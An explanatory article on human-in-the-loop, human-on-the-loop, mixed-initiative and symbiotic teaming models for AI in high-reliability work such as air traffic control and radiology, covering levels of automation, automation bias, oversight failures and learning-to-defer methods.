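# Human-in-the-loop, mixed-initiative and symbiotic teaming models for AI in high-reliability work

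## What is high-reliability work, and what are the three ways of working with AI?

High-reliability work is work in which a single failure can be catastrophic and organisations aim to keep failures very rare. Examples include running a nuclear plant, controlling air traffic, operating a power grid and giving anaesthetics. People in these fields have shared tasks with automatic systems for decades. AI adds systems that can read a scan, forecast a fault or recommend what to do next.

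People and AI can share the work in three broad ways. In human-in-the-loop work, the system cannot decide or act without a person's contribution. In mixed-initiative work, either the person or the AI can start, interrupt, hand over or take over parts of the task. Symbiotic teaming is a lasting arrangement in which the person and the AI depend on each other's contributions and adapt to each other.

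### Organisations that rarely fail

The idea of high reliability came from research on organisations at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, soon joined by the organisational theorist Karl Weick, were interested in catastrophes with organisational causes, such as the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal. The sociologist Charles Perrow had just argued that accidents are a normal occurrence in complex systems with tightly linked parts. The Berkeley group looked for counterexamples among organisations that seemed likely to fail but had not. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts lists the original cases as the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. An early article, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin,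 La Porte and Roberts, 1987), instead gives the third case as the management of the electricity grid by Pacific Gas & Electric, the company that ran Diablo Canyon.

Much of what kept people safe on the carriers was not in any manual. Almost the whole crew changed every forty months or so, and nearly everyone was continually both teaching and training. The formal hierarchy was steep, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to halt everything if they saw a danger, and faced no penalty for a mistaken call. Crews were also wary of new equipment. Rochlin and colleagues watched operators use grease pencils to log data from sophisticated radars. Operators still worked this way because the Navy changed a proven method only after some unit had demonstrated an improvement in the field.

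In 1993 Rochlin set out six criteria for a high-reliability organisation, which Roberts reproduces. The organisation must stay reliable or lose its permission to operate. The public also expects high output from it, so it cannot make itself safer by doing less. It cannot easily trade a little safety for a little capacity. It avoids learning by trial and error, for fear that "the first error will be the last trial". It has to manage complex technology in real time, even though it can foresee events only in outline. Outsiders notice and criticise any decline in its safety or service almost at once. The reluctance to learn by trial and error matters most for AI, because software developers usually improve a product by releasing it and fixing what goes wrong.

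Weick and Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected*, turned the research into five practices that other organisations could copy: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience and deference to expertise. Deference to expertise means that in a crisis, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. Weick and Sutcliffe had people in mind, and it is much less clear who should decide once an AI system outperforms the staff on part of a task. The three models are, in effect, different answers to that question.

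Roberts concedes that contributors to this research have never agreed on a definition, and that most studies begin by choosing organisations the researchers already think are reliable. Without a comparison group of organisations that failed, nobody can be sure that the five practices cause the good record, because failing organisations might have followed them too. Defining the term by the work avoids part of this problem, since even a badly run nuclear plant does high-reliability work.

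### Why rare failures leave little evidence

Organisations that almost never fail have few failures to study. Mid-air collisions are so rare that air traffic control providers instead track losses of separation, when two aircraft come closer than the required minimum. *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), a paper from the providers' industry body, CANSO, gives typical minimums of three or five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Even these events are rare. CANSO and the international controllers' federation, IFATCA, reported 966 in the 24.4 million flights that 31 providers handled in 2022, or about one in 25,000 flights (0.004 per cent). Their paper *Moving Beyond Compliance Measurement* (2024) gives a figure of 0.007 per cent, which appears to be an average of the providers' separate rates.

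Small counts make it hard to tell whether a change has helped. A provider handling 500,000 flights a year at the pooled rate would expect about 20 losses of separation. If a new AI tool halved the true risk, the provider would expect about ten the following year. But chance alone routinely moves counts of this size by three to five in either direction, so comparing the two years would give only weak evidence of a very large improvement.

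A record without failures is strong evidence of high reliability only if it is very long. If the chance of failure on each flight is *p*, and flights are independent, the chance of *n* flights without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so *n* flights without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3/*n*. To show that a tool causes fewer than one collision in ten million flights, a provider would need some 30 million flights with no collision, more than all 31 providers handled in 2022. Similarly, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that demonstrating the reliability of driverless cars on deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving and sometimes hundreds of billions. The test fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to drive that far.

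Counting more common events, such as breaches of the minimum distance between aircraft, provides more data but doesn't directly measure the risk of an accident. Two aircraft can keep the legal distance while on converging paths that are safe only if one turns on time, as happens every day on approaches to parallel runways. Others can breach the minimum with little risk. CANSO therefore proposes scoring each pair of aircraft by the time left before they would meet if nobody intervened, a method that can flag thousands of encounters a day. Early work suggests that the highest scores agree with fuller models of collision risk, though CANSO calls for more research on the link. Researchers studying people who work with AI face a similar choice. They can make failures common in a simulator, count minor errors in real work, or examine the few accidents in depth. With each method, what they measure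 differs somewhat from the catastrophes that matter.

### One tool, three arrangements

A hypothetical AI tool for air traffic controllers shows how the models differ. Two airliners are converging at 35,000 feet. The tool projects that in six minutes they will pass two nautical miles apart, where the rules require five. Sending one down to 34,000 feet would solve the problem, but its pilots will descend only when they receive a clearance, which is air traffic control's instruction and permission to do so.

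With a human in the loop, the tool drafts the clearance, which reaches the cockpit only if the controller approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default and a person can stop or change what it does, so the tool would send the clearance unless the controller stopped it. Requiring approval protects against a bad clearance, but it does not make it safe for her to do nothing, because the aircraft keep flying towards each other while the draft waits for her.

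In a mixed-initiative version, either side may propose a solution or take over. The controller might give the tool all the flights crossing her sector at a steady height and keep the climbing and descending ones herself. When a thunderstorm breaks up the usual routes, the tool might hand some flights back, or she might reclaim one because the pilot sounds confused. The tool might also interrupt her about a conflict she has not seen. Because control can shift, both sides have the added task of tracking who is responsible for each aircraft at every moment.

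Symbiotic teaming would develop over months. The tool would adjust to a controller who prefers small early turns to late changes of height, and would time its suggestions to suit her. She would learn that its forecasts are excellent in settled weather and poor around storms, and plan her shifts around that. Each would come to rely on the other for part of the job, a goal that dates back to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 paper on "man-computer symbiosis". Because both keep adjusting, a pair that the provider tested in January would be working somewhat differently by June.

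### Levels and stages of automation

In a 1978 report on undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked such arrangements by ten levels of automation, from full human control to full machine control. Here is the scale in its commonly reprinted form, applied to the separation tool.

| Level | What the tool does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the controller finds and solves the conflict |
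| 2 | Offers a full set of possible clearances |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Sends the recommended clearance if the controller approves |
| 6 | Sends it unless the controller vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Sends it, then informs the controller |
| 8 | Sends it, and informs the controller only if she asks |
| 9 | Sends it, and informs the controller only if its own rules call for that |
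| 10 | Decides and acts on everything, ignoring the controller |

The version of the tool that requires approval is at level 5, and at level 6 the controller is on the loop. A mixed-initiative system has no fixed level. It might operate at level 4 for one aircraft and level 7 for another, then swap them a minute later. The scale does not measure how far person and machine have adapted to each other, so it cannot identify symbiotic teaming.

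A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the machine does, so two systems with the same overall level can leave people with quite different jobs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides tasks into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Air traffic controllers' short-term conflict alerts automate much of the analysis by warning that two aircraft are about to come too close, but the controller chooses the remedy. The collision avoidance system in an airliner's cockpit also chooses the action, telling the pilots to climb or descend, though in most aircraft the pilots still fly the manoeuvre.

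A person can keep a great deal of authority when routine work is highly automated, provided that they can actually watch the system and step in. In the supervisory control that Sheridan described, the person sets the goals, watches the system and steps in when something goes wrong. Readers have often taken the levels to imply that any gain for the machine is a loss for the person, but the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022), a chapter from the US scientific advisory body, calls that reading inaccurate.

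### What automation does to the person's job

That condition is hard to meet. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which reviewed thirty years of research for the US military, found that people have serious difficulty monitoring complex automation.

Two concepts apply with or without AI. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Workload is how much attention and effort a task demands from a person. Both were problems in the control tower at Washington's Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River. The 67 deaths made it the worst US aviation accident since November 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), a statement from the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. One controller was covering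 both helicopters and local airline traffic. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he was handling 12 aircraft in the last 90 seconds and that, by his own account, he had told his supervisor about ten minutes earlier that he felt "a little overwhelmed".

The investigators mainly blamed a helicopter route too close to a runway approach and a system that relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. But the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* also lists the tower team's high workload and loss of situation awareness as causes, and recommends conflict alerts that show controllers how severe each conflict is. An AI tool might have reduced that controller's workload, but it might equally have increased it by producing drafts the controller had to read and approve.

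The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of noticing a fault and taking over after a period of watching automation work. Suppose the separation tool has managed a sector without error for three quiet hours and then misjudges one aircraft's climb. The controller must notice the mistake among dozens of flights that she did not arrange. She must then work out where each is going and what instructions its pilots have, and find a solution, perhaps within two minutes. Her workload goes from very low to very high just when her situation awareness is poorest.

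Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, an air traffic controller who is used to good recommendations from a tool may approve a left turn even though the radar display plainly shows another aircraft on the left. This bias makes the controller's check less effective. Suppose the tool is wrong once in 1,000 clearances. If the controller judged independently and caught 99 of every 100 errors, one bad clearance in 100,000 would get through. If she approved half of the errors because the tool recommended them, one in 2,000 would get through. The National Academies state that "humans cannot be viewed as independent adjudicators of AI recommendations".

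A controller who ignores the tool loses its correct warnings too, so the aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. If the tool is right 99.9% of the time in clear weather and 90% of the time near thunderstorms, a controller with calibrated trust approves its suggestions quickly on a clear day and checks every one when storms build. She could not work this out from a single average accuracy figure, and she would learn it slowly from experience, because a tool that seldom fails gives her few chances to see where it fails.

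### Unsettled labels

The names of the three models come from separate fields. "Human-in-the-loop" comes from control engineering, where the loop is the cycle of measuring and correcting. Machine-learning researchers later adopted the term for people who label data or check outputs. "Mixed-initiative" comes from AI research on dialogue and planning. The language of teams draws on the psychology of human crews, including studies of military teams, submarines and Antarctic stations that date back to the 1950s and 1960s.

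Writers now mix these vocabularies freely. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) lists ten overlapping terms. It defines human-machine "collaboration" and "teaming" in essentially the same way, as people and machines interacting toward a shared goal. It defines "symbiosis" as a mutually beneficial pairing of human expertise with machine computation, but does not require the two to adapt to each other over time.

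Some researchers object to the word "team". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that it misleads users about what the machine can do, and prefers terms such as "supertool" that make clear the person is in charge. The National Academies committee defended the word, arguing that a team is defined by interdependence. A search dog can therefore be a teammate, but a map is not one, even though a soldier relies on it. The committee accepted that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being effective teammates. Yet the definition it cites requires only that people and AI systems must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. All three versions of the separation tool would meet this definition, including the one that can do nothing until the controller approves.

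## How can you tell which model a system follows?

People use the labels loosely, so it is safest to classify a system by what happens when it runs. Three questions are enough for most systems. Would there be an output if the person did nothing? Who may start, interrupt or reassign work? Do the person and the AI depend on each other, and does each adapt to the other? *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which drew on a literature review and interviews, covers much the same three points under the names agency, interaction and adaptation.

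### Would there be an output without the person?

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop depends on what she causes, although the words suggest it depends on where she stands. A person is in the loop if the process can never produce an effective decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces its decision whenever nobody outside it steps in, but she could still prevent, change or override that decision, or the process itself. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

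The distinction explains why the step from level 5 to level 6 on the levels-of-automation scale matters more than the steps around it. Suppose an emergency elsewhere in the sector occupies the air traffic controller for two minutes. At level 5, where the separation tool sends a clearance only if she approves it, the draft is still waiting when she looks back. At level 6, where the tool sends the clearance unless she vetoes it in time, the aircraft is already descending. The step is only one more increment of machine authority on the scale, but it means that her failure to respond now allows the clearance instead of blocking it.

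Watching an operator for an hour might not reveal whether she is in the loop or on it. If she vetoes a level 6 clearance and sends a better one, that outcome depends on her, just as it would if she were in the loop. The two arrangements differ when she does nothing, because every output requires her action if she is in the loop but goes ahead without it if she is on the loop.

Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of on-the-loop correction by when they happen. In synchronous correction, a person can step in before a decision takes effect. In asynchronous correction, someone reviews the logs each day or week and adjusts the system, which improves later decisions but comes too late to stop earlier ones. In anticipatory correction, someone sets limits in advance, such as a minimum height below which the tool may not clear aircraft, and revises them after seeing how the system behaves. Synchronous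 review can happen hours after the AI produces its output. If a hospital sends out the day's AI-written letters at midnight unless a doctor pulls one, her evening review is synchronous because she can still stop a letter. Where a single failure can be catastrophic, asynchronous review alone is a weak safeguard, because it begins only after the first bad decision has taken effect.

Other writers define these terms differently. Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich (2025), in *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*, studied customer-service platforms from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow. They use "human-in-the-loop" for an AI that works alone and passes a case to a person when it is unsure. One ServiceNow chatbot does this when its confidence in what the customer wants falls below a threshold, typically around 60 per cent. They call mandatory approval "human-in-command", whereas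 Baum and Laux would call it in the loop. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) follows a third usage, calling a system "AI-in-the-loop" when the AI only advises and a person decides. A contract that promises a human in the loop could therefore mean that a person approves everything, or that a person sees only the cases the AI is unsure about.

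The chatbot also exposes a gap in Baum and Laux's definitions. As a single process, it fits neither definition, because it sends confident answers on its own but holds doubtful ones for a person. Classifying the two kinds of answer separately solves this. A person is in the loop for the doubtful answers. Nobody is in the loop for the confident ones, and possibly nobody is on the loop either, which matters a good deal if the AI can be confident and wrong.

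### Who may start, interrupt or reassign work?

In mixed-initiative work, control shifts with context and capability rather than staying fixed, according to *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026). *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) separates the questions of whether the system should take the initiative, when, and in what mode.

You can apply the test by listing every event that moves work from one side to the other and noting who can trigger it. Wulf and colleagues found three such triggers: a fixed step in the workflow, an escalation by an AI that is unsure, and a supervisor's own decision to step in. A fixed step gives neither side any initiative, escalation gives it only to the AI, and stepping in gives it only to the person. The mixed-initiative version of the separation tool passes the test because both sides can move a flight.

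Alarms are hard to classify. A conflict alert can interrupt an air traffic controller, so the machine has some initiative, but it cannot take over a flight from the controller or hand one back. If every alarm counted, almost any modern control room would be mixed-initiative, and the term would not help tell systems apart. The term is more useful if it is reserved for systems in which responsibility for part of the task can pass from person to machine and back.

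By that standard, researchers study mixed initiative less often than talk of collaboration suggests. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) describes a review of more than 100 studies. In the two most common patterns, the AI gives its answer either before the person does or afterwards. In both, the designers set the order of turns in advance.

### Does each side depend on and adapt to the other?

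*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) defines dependence between agents using each action's preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and its effects, which it adds to the world. Agent *i* depends on agent *j* when the effects of an action by *j* are among the preconditions of a later action by *i*, or add(*aⱼ*) ⊆ pre(*aᵢ*). The dependence is constructive only if the exchange also contributes to the goal and is not circular. For example, if one cook passes another an onion and gets it straight back, the dependence is not constructive.

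This definition is easy to meet, even for a plain human-in-the-loop system. At level 5, the controller cannot approve a clearance until the tool has drafted it, and the tool cannot send it until she has approved it. Mutual dependence alone therefore cannot identify symbiotic teaming. The evidence has to come from adaptation and from how long the arrangement lasts.

Two comparisons in a simulator would show whether a controller and her AI tool have adapted to each other. If her results get worse when engineers reset the tool to its factory settings, the tool had adapted to her, or at least to her sector. If she still does better with the reset tool than an equally skilled colleague who has never used it, she has adapted to the tool.

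Few experiments on "human-AI teams" involve close, long-term teamwork. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 such studies using categories from the psychology of human teams. In the largest group, with 18 studies, the AI contributes first and the person then makes the final decision. Closer forms of dependence, in which the partners go back and forth or all work at once, appear mostly in teams that form for one task and then disband. By their coding, only five of the 54 studies combined close dependence with a long-term working arrangement. Even that count is generous, because the coding reflects how long such a team would probably last in real life, not how long the experiment ran.

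### Thinking with the system or through it

Baum and Laux add a separate axis, which concerns how the person forms a judgement. In complementary intelligence, the person could in principle reach the same judgement by independent means. In hybrid intelligence, the judgement could not have the same content without the system, because the system shapes what the person perceives or how she reasons. The difference is one of degree, and it combines freely with the causal test:

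- **In the loop, complementary:** a judge weighs a risk score alongside her own reading of the case and must still pass the sentence.
- **In the loop, hybrid:** a surgeon operates through an augmented-reality display that marks tissue boundaries she could not otherwise see.
- **On the loop, complementary:** an operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in when her own assessment calls for it.
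- **On the loop, hybrid:** an intensive-care doctor can override an early-warning system, but years of using it have taught her to see danger the way its models do.

The intensive-care case is the most troubling for safety because the doctor may have learned to miss any pattern of decline that the system misses. She can still act against the system, but she may be a less independent check than she appears. Hybrid intelligence also differs from symbiotic teaming. A surgeon could rely on a display for everything she sees, even if the display works the same way for every surgeon.

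### The models side by side

The table sets out the three models and adds human-on-the-loop because the causal test clearly distinguishes it from them. Some entries rest more on judgement than on measurement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest control, prone to rubber-stamping when volume is high. It also notes that on-the-loop control relies on human vigilance, which declines over time. Wulf and colleagues likewise conclude that mandatory approval demands the most attention per item, but they inferred this from product documents and did not measure workload.

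| | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop | Mixed-initiative | Symbiotic teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Initiative** | Often the AI proposes; the person must contribute | The AI acts; the person may step in | Either side can start, interrupt, hand over or take over | Either side, in ways the pair has worked out over time |
| **Default when the person does nothing** | No output, though the underlying problem continues | The AI's decision takes effect | Depends on who holds that part of the task | Depends on the part; the AI also loses input it relies on |
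| **Information flow** | Proposal and evidence to the person; a decision back | Steady status reports to the person; occasional corrections back | Both ways, including who holds what | Both ways, including what each has learned about the other |
| **Adaptation** | Not required | Not required | Roles shift during the task | Both sides change over weeks or months |
| **Time needed** | Enough to judge each case before it becomes urgent | Enough to notice and correct before the action takes effect | Enough to hand over and rebuild situation awareness | Handover time, plus a long period of shared work |
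| **Typical failure** | Approval without scrutiny | A lapse in vigilance | Each side thinks the other has the task | Shared blind spots; poor performance when one partner changes |

### Hard cases

Suppose a hospital requires a doctor to sign every AI-drafted prescription, and she signs without reading. She is in the loop, because no prescription takes effect without her signature. Baum and Laux accept this, but they reserve "oversight" for someone whom the organisation has prepared and placed to monitor the system and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce risk. The doctor does not meet that standard, though an attentive person on the loop may. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), citing Human Rights Watch and other reporting from 2024, describes similar cases in which officers approved the outputs of AI-assisted targeting systems after as little as twenty seconds, spent mainly on confirming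 a demographic characteristic.

A car can follow several models at once. Baum and Laux imagine one that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route around traffic and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, which she can override. The braking is too fast for her to correct. If she can adjust its sensitivity beforehand, she has anticipatory control over it; otherwise she has no part in it. The driving as a whole is also mixed-initiative if the car can return control to her and she can take the wheel.

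The car also shows that the classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the process, so it makes sense to classify each action that could cause serious harm separately. The driver has to enter a destination before the journey starts, so a manufacturer could accurately say that every journey has a human in the loop. A buyer would not learn from this whether a human has any control over the braking.

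A surgeon using an augmented-reality overlay can be fully in the loop and still provide almost no independent check on some of the AI's errors. If the AI labels a stretch of nerve as ordinary tissue, the error becomes part of what she sees, and she may have no separate view to compare it with. Her role still looks safer than the unread signature, because she is skilled, attentive and must make every cut herself. Whether the arrangement is also symbiotic depends on whether she and the overlay adapt to each other over many operations.

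One person may also hold two roles. The driver who must set the destination also monitors the automatic driving. An air traffic controller who works with the separation tool is part of the process and also the first person in a position to notice that the tool is going wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats user and overseer as roles, so one person can fill both. But using a system all day builds familiarity and may reduce the detachment needed to judge it.

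Both papers recommend further layers of oversight. In Gaube and colleagues' worked example of air traffic control, controllers and their supervisors oversee the AI in real time, engineers and experienced controllers look for patterns in the recommendations that staff accepted or rejected, and compliance staff check the whole process against regulations. Gaube and colleagues note that real-time oversight may fail if the controller and supervisor are unclear about who is responsible, or if the controller is too busy. Baum and Laux add that designers can show the user where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark. These measures give someone a chance to notice when the user is not judging independently, but they do not make her independent.

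### When the label has no substance

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that "human in the loop" now works much as "green" does in misleading environmental advertising. Vendors and commentators use it to imply safety without saying what the person does. The phrase misleads partly because it blends two kinds of loop. In a control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machinery. In an information loop, as when a colleague promises to keep someone in the loop, the person hears what is going on but nobody normally expects her to act. A supplier can therefore offer an information loop to a buyer who imagines a control loop.

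Wilson and colleagues go further and say that decision systems contain no real loop, because the decision does not return to where the information came from. This is true of a one-off loan decision, but much less so of high-reliability work. When a controller clears an aircraft to descend, the radar shows its new height and she acts on what she sees. Wilson and colleagues' complaint about vagueness still holds, though. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three separate jobs: preventing unintended harm, as in aviation; authorising consequential actions, as with autonomous weapons; and supplying feedback to train a model. Someone who labels training data is in a loop, but is not there to stop a bad decision when the system is in use.

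*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) similarly criticizes developers of AI systems that do scientific research, who often cite a human in the loop without specifying what the person verifies, what information she sees or how anyone tracks her accuracy. Readers could check a claim that included those details. For the separation tool, a developer might state that no clearance reaches a cockpit until the sector controller approves it, and that she sees the radar picture and the projected paths as well as the recommendation. The developer would also give the time she usually has to review a draft, confirm that she can reject it without penalty, and report how many planted errors controllers caught in the last simulator test.

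The planted errors matter because ordinary records can be hard to interpret. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) points out that if reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, either the model is very good or the review is only a formality, which the paper calls "fictional human oversight". *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight either, and recommends reading such figures alongside individual cases.

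If the tool is again wrong once in 1,000 clearances, a controller who catches 99 per cent of its errors will correctly reject about one draft in 1,000, and one who catches half will correctly reject about one in 2,000. Their records could look identical over a few weeks. If each were given 100 planted errors in a simulator, the first should catch about 99 and the second about 50. People may be more alert when they know they are being tested, so both controllers would probably catch a smaller share of errors in real work.

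## How does a human-in-the-loop pipeline work, and when does the check reduce errors?

A human-in-the-loop pipeline passes AI outputs to a person at a set point in the process. In the main designs, the reviewer approves every output, handles only the cases the AI is unsure about, or judges every case before seeing the AI's answer. Organisations also check samples of outputs afterwards, although this is not strictly a human-in-the-loop design. Any of these checks reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces.

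### Approving every output

Suppose a hospital has an AI tool that marks chest X-rays as clear or as needing follow-up. The tool drafts a result for each image and adds it to a queue. A radiologist looks at the image and the draft, then approves or changes the result. The result goes to the doctor who ordered the scan only after this review. A Salesforce customer-service product that Wulf and colleagues examined follows the same order. The AI collects the background and drafts a reply, and an employee either edits it or sends it with one click.

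In a variant of this design, the workflow stops at a fixed step that only a person may perform. Wulf and colleagues describe, for example, a system that detects a machine fault, starts the response and then assigns a task to a technician. This guarantees that a person takes part, but she will catch an earlier mistake only if her task gives her a reason to look at the AI's earlier work.

Three quantities determine whether approval reduces errors. Let *e* be the share of the tool's results that are wrong. Let *d* be the share of those errors that the radiologist catches and corrects, and let *f* be the share of correct results that she spoils by changing them to something wrong. She misses a share 1 − *d* of the tool's errors and creates new ones in a share *f* of the results that were right, so

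error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose a hospital reviewer corrects 70 per cent of an AI tool's errors but makes 1 per cent of its correct results wrong. If the tool is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the errors she misses come to 0.6 per cent of all results and the ones she introduces come to 0.98 per cent. The total is 1.58 per cent, so her review reduces errors. If the tool is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the total is 0.3 + 0.99 = 1.29 per cent, so her review increases errors. Her skill is the same in both cases, but the better tool gives her fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct results to get wrong.

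| Tool's error rate | Error rate after review | Share of her changes that are improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.45% | 79% |
| 2% | 1.58% | 59% |
| 1% | 1.29% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 1.03% | 7% |

Review reduces errors when *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently when *e* is above *f*/(*d* + *f*). For this radiologist, the break-even error rate for the tool is about 1.4 per cent. However accurate the tool becomes, the error rate after her review stays above 1 per cent, because she still spoils one correct result in a hundred. With a tool that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the hospital might not notice that her review adds errors. In 10,000 scans she would make 70 good corrections, which are easy to count and praise, but she would also spoil 99 correct results with changes that looked like corrections at the time.

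This result is consistent with a broader meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Scaraggi and colleagues, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but in high-reliability work they rarely are. An air traffic controller who rejects a good clearance usually causes a delay, while one who approves a bad clearance may cause a collision. If each error the reviewer corrects would have done ten times as much harm as each one she introduces, the break-even point falls from 1.4 per cent to about 0.14 per cent. Requiring a reviewer to approve every output is therefore easiest to justify where her own mistakes do little harm. It is harder to justify for the X-rays, since a radiologist who overrules a correct "needs follow-up" may send home a patient with cancer.

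### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A human reviewer helps most where the tool is weakest, so many pipelines send reviewers only the cases on which the tool has low confidence. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes how to do this for yes-or-no questions with two thresholds. For example, a screening tool might give each scan a score between 0 and 1. It marks scans below the lower threshold as clear, marks those above the upper threshold for follow-up, and passes the rest to a person. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, an AI risk score similarly determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan.

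Suppose the tool that is wrong 2 per cent of the time reads 10,000 scans and makes 200 errors. Its 1,000 least confident results contain 110 of them, an error rate of 11 per cent, and the other 9,000 contain 90, a rate of 1 per cent. If the radiologist reviews only the 1,000 uncertain results, she leaves about 42 errors there, which makes a total of 132 with the 90 in the unreviewed results. If she reviewed all 10,000, she would do ten times the work and leave 158 errors, because she would introduce more errors than she corrected among the confident results.

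The gain depends on how well the tool's confidence tracks its accuracy. If the errors were spread evenly, the uncertain tenth would contain only 20 of the 200, and about 196 errors would remain after her review. Even if confidence usually tracks accuracy, some confident errors will still escape her review, for example on a rare disease or a new kind of scanner that was not in the tool's training data.

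The traditional way to set the threshold is to assign a constant penalty, *c*, to each case the tool passes to a person, measured as a fraction of the penalty for an error. The tool should then answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.1, for instance, it should answer only when it is at least 90 per cent sure. Computer scientists call this rejection learning, and it goes back to work by C. K. Chow in the 1950s and 1970.

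### Learning to defer

Under a deferral rule, the AI passes some cases to a person instead of deciding them. Training the AI with the same penalty for every deferred case implies that the person is equally good at all of them. Madras and colleagues explain the problem with a tool that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. The tool learns that it is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so it passes them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient would be better off with the tool's uncertain answer. In learning to defer, a developer trains the system to account for the strengths and weaknesses of both the person and the AI.

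Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the problem a general mathematical form. The expected loss of a decision is the average harm it would do across cases that look the same. For a case *x*, the AI should defer when

expected loss of the AI on *x* > expected loss of the person on *x* + *c*(*x*)

where *c*(*x*) is the cost of asking about that case. If every error counts as 1 and asking is free, the AI defers whenever the person is more likely to be right than the AI's best answer.

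For example, suppose the X-ray tool gives its best answer an 80 per cent chance of being right, so its expected loss is 0.20. Consulting the radiologist adds a penalty of 0.05, so twenty consultations count as much as one error. If the radiologist gets 12 per cent of such scans wrong, her expected loss plus the penalty is 0.17, and the tool should defer to her. If she gets 18 per cent wrong, the total is 0.23, and the tool should give its own answer.

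The developer has to estimate these probabilities from past cases that have both the expert's decision and the correct answer. Mozannar and Sontag's method adds "defer" to the list of possible answers. Training rewards the model for choosing the correct answer on every case, and also for choosing "defer" on cases that the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the rule above when every error counts as 1 and asking the expert adds no penalty.

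The method also trains the AI's answers and its deferrals together, which matters when the model is too simple to learn every kind of case. In Mozannar and Sontag's illustration, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and a simple model that tries to fit both groups does badly on each. The pipeline would make fewer errors if the model learned the smaller group well and left the larger one to the expert. A developer who first built the most accurate stand-alone model, and only then decided when it should defer, would miss this solution. The best AI for a pipeline may therefore perform worse on its own than another model would, which would make it a poor choice if the expert were ever absent.

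Later research has tried to fix weaknesses in the early methods. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that some of these methods, including Mozannar and Sontag's, do not guarantee that training will find an error-free way to divide the cases, even when the chosen type of model can represent one.

Other methods also choose between several experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested this on small photographs of animals and vehicles that people had labelled. The researchers created three simulated experts from groups of these labels, adding noise so that each was reliable on only four of the ten categories. They compared their method with a rule that kept the AI's answer if it was at least 50 per cent confident and otherwise picked an expert at random. Their method sent pictures to better-suited experts, whose answers were substantially more accurate.

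Most of this evidence comes from simulated or altered human decision-makers. Madras and colleagues used artificial decision-makers because data on real ones was hard to obtain, and Mozannar and Sontag's experts for chest X-rays were synthetic. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis does not cover missing records of expert decisions, changes in how experts behave, or limits on when they are available, all of which a hospital would face. If a hospital's radiologist has read 20 scans showing a certain rare disease and got two wrong, her true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent, so the rule could easily assign such scans to the wrong decision-maker.

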